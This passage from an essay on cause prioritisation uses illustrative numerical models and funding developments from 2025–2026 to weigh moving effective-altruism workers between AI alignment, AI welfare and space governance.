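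Persuasion could use a member's time even more efficiently. If a member spends a year convincing 20 specialists to each give a tenth of their time to the question for a year, the result is two years of full-time work, compared with one if the member does the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the small number of experts as an opportunity, because there are few people to convince. 80,000 Hours has also heard that many people in space law are unusually open to new ideas.

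Openness may not be enough. Forethought says that the relevant parties don't discuss large-scale expansion seriously, presumably because they consider it extremely unlikely within 10–30 years. A space lawyer can't easily evaluate a claim about how fast AI will improve, and raising it in Vienna may damage their credibility. The movement can probably contribute most by explaining the AI forecasts and their weaknesses, then letting the lawyers decide what the treaties need.

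A commenter on *Space governance problem profile* thinks that influencing SpaceX or a few similar companies could matter more than helping diplomats write multilateral rules, since SpaceX is well placed to dominate early settlement of the Moon or Mars. But the company's interests make it harder to persuade than a law professor, and the movement has no obvious advantage in persuading it.

### Whether the work can wait

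The main objection is that people should leave these questions until much better AI advice is available. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons for waiting. Rules written now may be worse than rules written later, and they may have no effect anyway, because AGI could transform politics before anyone settles space. According to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, even the AI 2040 supplement says that defining torture and slavery precisely may take reflection by a superintelligence.

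*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that rules on asteroid mining are likely to come soon and could set precedents for much larger claims. The paper expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours in March 2025 that he expects governments to adopt AI more slowly than companies, partly because of rules on procurement and data privacy. A company could therefore use superintelligent advice to claim resources before the ministry responsible for stopping it is allowed to use similar AI.

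But the reply needs two things to be true. Important claims have to become fixed before good AI advice can guide them, and today's work has to affect how that happens. Suppose the work is worth 5 if both are true and nothing otherwise. A 40% chance of the first, and a 25% chance of the second given the first, produce the weight of 0.5 used above:

5 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.5.

If the second chance is below about 8%, the member should stay in alignment.

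There are good reasons to put it that low. A treaty lasts only as long as someone enforces it, and a settlement with strong defences can last even if everyone considers it illegal. Early law could therefore be useless even if early claims are permanent. *On owning galaxies* doubts that property rights will survive superintelligence. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks whoever first starts building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would have a high chance of gaining decisive power, unless AGI has already settled the matter on Earth.

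Law can still matter before anyone has that much power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if a grab for resources clearly breaks international law, other countries are more likely to intervene while they still can. For that, the rule must be clear enough for governments to recognise a violation quickly, and Article II isn't. Countries may also give up distant claims readily now, because they care little about what happens centuries from now. 80,000 Hours suggests this but isn't sure that it happens in practice, and countries may easily break a promise that required no sacrifice to make.

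The objection is strongest against choosing a final division of space and much weaker against rules that postpone the choice, such as a temporary ban on probes leaving the solar system without broad agreement. Those rules give people time to get the better advice. Forethought wants agreements to expire unless countries renew them. Its model is Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network. Countries signed interim agreements to set it up, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

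A rule that expires also does less damage if its drafters were wrong about AI. Even Forethought would settle the final code for its nightwatchmen only after careful reflection. Altruists should probably leave designing that code, or an auction for galaxies, for later. But a clause that keeps the question open has to be ready when diplomats next negotiate a treaty.

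## How many people should move, and when to move them back

A good case for moving the next person from alignment to AI welfare doesn't justify moving everyone. In the AI welfare comparison, a member of the movement added 0.040 in AI welfare, which had 50 workers, and 0.032 in alignment, which had 940. Each move adds one worker to AI welfare, which makes the next arrival less useful there. It also takes three ordinary workers' worth of labour out of alignment, which makes the people who remain there more valuable.

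| Members who have already moved | Value of one more in AI welfare | Value of the same person in alignment | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.038 | −0.352 |

On these invented figures, the movement should stop moving people after about ten. If 23 or more move, it does worse than if nobody had. This could easily happen, because a persuasive essay reaches everyone at once. If 50 readers each correctly conclude that one more person should move, and all of them do, the movement loses almost nine times as much as it would have gained from the first ten. So someone deciding whether to move needs to know how many others are about to make the same decision, as well as how many people work in the field today.

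The formula also implies that if everyone is equally productive, the best division of people makes w / L the same in every field. A problem with twice the weight should then have twice the workers.

### MacAskill's target shares

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill suggests that about 15% of the movement's people should work mainly on causes outside the classic ones, rising to 30% or more over time. He counts AI safety and biorisk among the classic causes, along with global health and factory farming. He would like 50% or more of the movement's people to think of the new areas as somewhere they might move in a few years.

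MacAskill doesn't derive these percentages from anything, but the rule gives a rough check on them. He thinks the new areas matter at least as much as alignment and biorisk combined, so they should have at least as many workers. If AI safety and biorisk take half of the people who stay in classic causes, they would have 42.5% of the movement when the new areas have 15%, his starting share. When the new areas have 30%, AI safety and biorisk would have 35%, which is close to the split the rule recommends. Counting people outside the movement would favour the new areas further, since far more outsiders work on alignment.

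His reason for starting low is that the new areas have few organisations or fellowships to take people in. He expects a period in which people talk about these problems a lot, a few of them build organisations or work out which approaches are viable, and most pursue other careers while watching for a chance to switch. The situation reminds him of work on AI takeover risk and biorisk around 2014.

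The comparison suggests a long wait. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes what followed in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, began funding the field in 2015 and found it short of both talented people and a clear strategy. In 2019, five years after the stage MacAskill describes, it gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows.

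AI welfare is moving faster. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026), a call for work on digital minds, lists several mentorship programmes that began supporting such work within the past year, including new fellowships at Cambridge and Neuromatch and individual projects at MATS. MacAskill's remark about missing fellowships is already out of date for this field, though mentors remain scarce. If every two people can train one newcomer a year, a field of 50 can take in 25 people in the first year and needs more than four years to reach 300. If 100 people arrive in the first year, 75 will have no supervisor.

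### When five people should go but one shouldn't

The calculation so far assumes that the first people to join a field are the most useful. But MacAskill suggests in a footnote that returns to the movement as a whole may increase at first and level off later, and the same could be true of a very young field. For example, testing whether a model's reports about itself are accurate may take an engineer to run the experiments, a philosopher to decide what would count as accuracy, and someone to raise the money, and each would achieve little without the others.

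Suppose n newcomers to such a field produce 4n² / (n² + 25) units of value between them, and each gives up 0.2 units by leaving their old work. (The scale is unrelated to the earlier one.)

| Newcomers | Value produced | Value given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2.88 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 3.76 | 4.00 | −0.24 |

A person who considers only their own move will correctly conclude that they should stay where they are, and if everyone reasons this way, the field never starts. Five people could solve this by each agreeing to move if the other four do. Or a funder could recruit a founder and pay for the whole team.

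Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, moving money between causes until the last dollar does about as much good in each. But its chief executive writes that for many of its best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or in effect create the organisation. Once there was something to fund, the grant was far better than the minimum Coefficient Giving accepts. Funders remember their successes more readily than the founders who came to nothing, so this is evidence that such opportunities exist but not that they are common.

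### Whether early arrivals do harm

One commenter on MacAskill's post accepts that work on digital minds, AI character and similar problems may matter as much as AI safety, but wouldn't want marginal talent to go into it yet. Feedback and mentors are even scarcer there than in AI safety, so newcomers could easily achieve nothing or push a young field in a bad direction. The commenter might make an exception for people who are unusually good at such work, though alignment needs them too, and thinks everyone else should keep the new areas in mind for a move in three or four years.

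Even a small risk of harm can cancel a small advantage. Suppose a newcomer to AI welfare either adds 0.040 or, by misdirecting others, subtracts the same amount. If staying in alignment would add 0.032, moving is better only if the chance of doing harm is below 10%. Few people could be confident of that in a field where mistakes may take years to discover.

Adding many people to a field can also do harm, even if every newcomer is careful. Another commenter, who works on several of these problems, said he wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people working on them if everyone it added leaned towards consequentialism, because many sensible people who share one outlook can still distort how a field thinks. MacAskill answered a similar worry by asking whether it had been bad that effective altruists and rationalists did almost all the early work on alignment. Some work got done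 that otherwise wouldn't have, and he thinks that was better than none. This is a good reason for a few people to start, but it doesn't justify doubling a field with recruits from a single movement.

The advice to wait is also quickly becoming outdated. In the summer of 2026, *new round of digital minds funding opportunities at longview* (2026) told people who had been "waiting on the sidelines" that it was a good time to join. Longview wants applications, so it would naturally say this, but it could also cite a lot of progress in the past year on whether models can report their own internal states.

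Longview thinks the field's main bottleneck is its small number of people, and that research on which AI systems have the features that theories associate with consciousness should be at least ten times larger. If the whole field grew from 50 people to 500, and the last recruit still did as much good as a member of the movement does in alignment, AI welfare would need a weight of about 16, compared with 10 for alignment. Few people would give it that much weight. Tenfold growth is easier to accept if most of the recruits are neuroscientists, lawyers and social scientists, who give up much less by moving, and Longview's call is aimed partly at them.

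Waiting makes more sense for tasks whose results are hard to undo, such as running a public campaign for AI rights or writing an early definition that everyone adopts. If an experiment on a model is wrong, another group can repeat it and find the error, so inexperienced people can start with experiments.

### Ord's case for working on two risks at once

Even someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely may have reason to work on other problems too, as the philosopher Toby Ord argued in the comments on MacAskill's post. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a misaligned AI takes over, and a 90% chance that people squander most of the future's value even if it doesn't. The chance of a future close to the best possible is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Solving either problem completely would raise it to 10%, while halving both risks would raise it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. Ord thinks halving both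 would probably be easier than solving one completely.

MacAskill agreed but offered a less favourable case, in which the chance of takeover is still 90% and the other problems reduce the future's value by only half.

| | Ord's case | MacAskill's case |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 5% |
| Other problems solved completely | 10% | 10% |
| Takeover risk solved completely | 10% | 50% |
| Both halved | 30% | 41% |

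Ord's column gives the chance of a near-best future, and MacAskill's gives the expected value of the future as a share of the best possible. In MacAskill's case, ending takeover risk does more good than halving both, though he thinks halving both is probably easier.

No movement is likely to halve either risk, so it is more useful to compare smaller changes. In Ord's case, taking one percentage point off either risk does the same amount of good. In MacAskill's, a point off takeover risk raises the value of the future by 0.5 points, while a point off the other losses raises it by 0.1. If a one-point reduction takes the same work in both fields, everyone should work on preventing takeover until the chance of avoiding it has risen from 10% to 50%. A mixed effort makes sense before then only if reducing the other losses by a point takes less than a fifth of the work. That is plausible in fields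 where hardly anyone has tried yet, but the case for a mixed effort then depends again on neglect, which multiplying the probabilities doesn't establish.

Ord notes that other assumptions could defeat the case for mixing, for example that an aligned AI would solve the remaining problems itself.

### People who rank the causes differently

The division of labour is harder to arrange when people disagree about the weights. In *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018), Denise Melchin proposed that people work where they fit best relative to the rest of the movement, even on a cause they don't find compelling. She called this "talent trading". The example of Allison and Bettina comes from this proposal. The same problem arises between alignment and AI welfare.

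Suppose an engineer cares most about AI welfare and a philosopher cares most about alignment. Each produces 2 units a year in the field they prefer and 5 in the other. Each also thinks a unit in the other field is worth only a fifth of a unit in their own. The engineer would value the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Philosopher works on AI welfare | Philosopher works on alignment |
|---|---|---|
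| Engineer works on alignment | 6 | 1.4 |
| Engineer works on AI welfare | 7 | 2.4 |

Whatever the philosopher does, the engineer gets a better result by working on AI welfare. The philosopher's table is the same with the fields reversed, so both stay in the field they prefer and get 2.4, although each would get 6 if they swapped. Melchin suspected that the movement was stuck in an equilibrium like this, in which nobody cooperates because nobody expects anyone else to.

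The engineer doesn't need to trust anyone if the two causes seem close enough in importance. An engineer who values a unit of alignment at more than two-fifths of a unit of AI welfare should work on alignment whatever the philosopher does, because at two-fifths, five units of alignment are worth the same as two units of AI welfare (5 × 0.4 = 2). People need to trust each other when they think one cause matters far more than the other.

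Melchin suggested praising people who work outside their preferred cause and encouraging them to be open about it. She also suggested finding a donor who would compensate the cause that a person leaves. One commenter wondered what would happen if that donor ran out of money or lost interest after the career change.

Career swaps are also hard to cancel. If one person becomes vegetarian because another donates to charity, either can stop as soon as the other does. But after three years in the swap, the engineer may know a great deal about alignment and have forgotten much of what AI welfare needs. A commenter therefore advised people to swap only if both would lose about as much by withdrawing. Another commenter would accept only explicit agreements between two people, since someone who moves without one may add to whichever cause is already popular. A funder that supports both fields could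 make such an agreement easier by offering two grants on condition that both people accept.

### What a switch costs and how much time is left

In the example, moving an experienced researcher from alignment to AI welfare gained 0.008 a year. If the move requires a year of retraining in which they produce nothing, it loses 0.032, which takes four years to make up. Whether the move is worthwhile therefore depends on how many years of useful work remain before AI systems take it over.

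| Years left | Total if the researcher stays | Total if the researcher retrains for a year and moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.320 | 0.360 |

An advantage this small is worth acting on only if the person expects more than five useful years. In the space governance example, where moving gained 0.068 a year, the researcher would make up for the lost year in about six months. A commenter on MacAskill's post cautioned against moving people on too quickly once they have built up expertise, which seems right when the estimated gain is small.

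A student has to train for either field, so training makes little difference to the comparison. MacAskill argues that short timelines are a reason for students in particular to consider the new areas. In October 2025, he reasoned that a typical 20-year-old in a university group would need three years to start contributing to AI safety, which meant 2028 at the earliest. That would leave a few years of work if AI arrived around his median date, and almost none if it came sooner. Many of the other problems would still matter after the outcome of alignment was settled. He didn't consider the argument decisive, but expected it to get stronger over the next couple of years. He also took seriously the objection that AI safety is booming, so student groups that focus on it can recruit people who would ignore an effective altruism group.

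Students have the most to gain from entering a new field, but they also need the most supervision, which these fields lack. Moving a few experienced people first would help, even if short timelines make the move a sacrifice for them, because they can supervise the students who follow.

Some students will reasonably want to keep their options open. One first-year student, commenting on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, estimated a 25% chance that by 2040 AI will be able to do AI research by itself. Rushing into AI safety would be right if such AI came within five years, but would otherwise leave the student with shallow skills and little experience. The student planned to continue with a normal degree and switch quickly if, for example, cautious forecasters predicted AGI before 2040 or a government declared a national emergency.

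MacAskill accepts that work on the new areas is less valuable if AGI is only three years away, but he doubts that people should plan mainly for that case. With longer timelines, a movement has time to grow and make better-informed decisions. Very short timelines would be chaotic, so events would be harder to influence, and the future might be worth less even if humanity survived. He plans to keep his own focus for the next five years and then reassess it.

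### What 80,000 Hours and the funders did in 2026

80,000 Hours adopted part of MacAskill's agenda. Its May 2026 strategy focuses on misaligned AI, extreme concentration of power and biological risks from AI, which it calls the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026). Concentration of power is on MacAskill's list of additions, but so are AI welfare and space governance, which aren't among the three.

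Most of the new money went to alignment and related work. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also encouraged grantees to pay higher salaries and set up a team to plan for AI that transforms the world within a few years.

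Longview Philanthropy opened funding rounds for two of the neglected areas. Typical grants in its digital minds round were between $50,000 and $2 million, and it offered researchers $55,000 to $150,000 a year and stipends for people changing careers. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) covered twelve topics, from secret loyalties in AI models to the oversight of government AI, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. Both rounds closed in July.

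Some of the conditions address the problems above. In the power round, Longview preferred projects with short feedback loops and asked applicants how their work might backfire. For its digital minds career fellowships, it prioritized people who couldn't easily do the work without the money, which makes a grant less likely to pay for something that would have happened anyway.

The older causes grew as well. GiveWell (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for its recommendations that year. Coefficient Giving also invited proposals on how global health work should respond to transformative AI (Mousa (2026), *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*). Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) lists the available funding as $10–30 million. This lets people in global health apply their knowledge to AI without changing fields.

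So funders did start to pay for the new areas, but they spent far more on alignment, which may be reasonable, since a field of 50 people can't spend $1 billion well. If the alignment money increases the alignment workforce in the example by half, to 1,410, the number of members who should move to AI welfare rises from about ten to about 37. If it triples the workforce, the number rises to 115. But the money can also be spent on computing and higher pay without adding anyone, and Coefficient Giving still sees more promising projects than people to work on them. Until new researchers arrive, anyone who leaves alignment may be hard to replace.

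### When to compare again

The inputs can change within months. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by the autumn its main AI safety programmes were on track to almost triple. A yearly review seems the minimum, with an extra one whenever something important changes. In the worked example, these changes would justify a new comparison:

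| What changes | When to compare again | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount in AI welfare | It rises from 50 to about 63 | Stop sending people from alignment |
| Headcount in alignment | It falls from 940 to 750 | Stop sending people from alignment |
| Funding for alignment | It produces many more researchers, not just higher pay | Send more people to AI welfare |
| Pay in AI welfare | Good candidates outnumber the jobs | Send only people with projects nobody else would do |
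| Pay in alignment | Employers cut it and posts stay empty | Encourage people to return |
| Timelines | Fewer than five useful years seem to remain | Keep experienced staff where they are |

Choosing the thresholds in advance helps, because people who have built a career on a problem will find reasons to stay. MacAskill thinks movements lose much of their impact by getting stuck on old priorities, and gives environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power as an example. 80,000 Hours says it would change its strategy if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem, but its strategy page lists no event that would trigger this. A forum user, untanglerfish, had asked 80,000 Hours after its 2025 shift towards AGI to promise publicly that it would broaden its focus again if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030.

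A movement also needs people who can notice that it has gone too far. A commenter on a 2026 post by Matt Reardon warned that the talented people best placed to help effective altruism correct its course, those outside AI, have less and less reason to take part because fewer conversations at its conferences are useful to them and they find it harder to make friends there. If they leave, the movement may have money for its older causes but too few people who know how to restart the work.

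Moving people back uses up working time even when the thresholds are clear. Suppose AI welfare grows to 80 workers, so that one more member adds 0.025 there and 0.032 in alignment. A former alignment researcher who needs a year to catch up would then need almost four more years of work to make up for the lost one. Unless the gap is large, the movement should leave such people where they are and send the next group of students to alignment.
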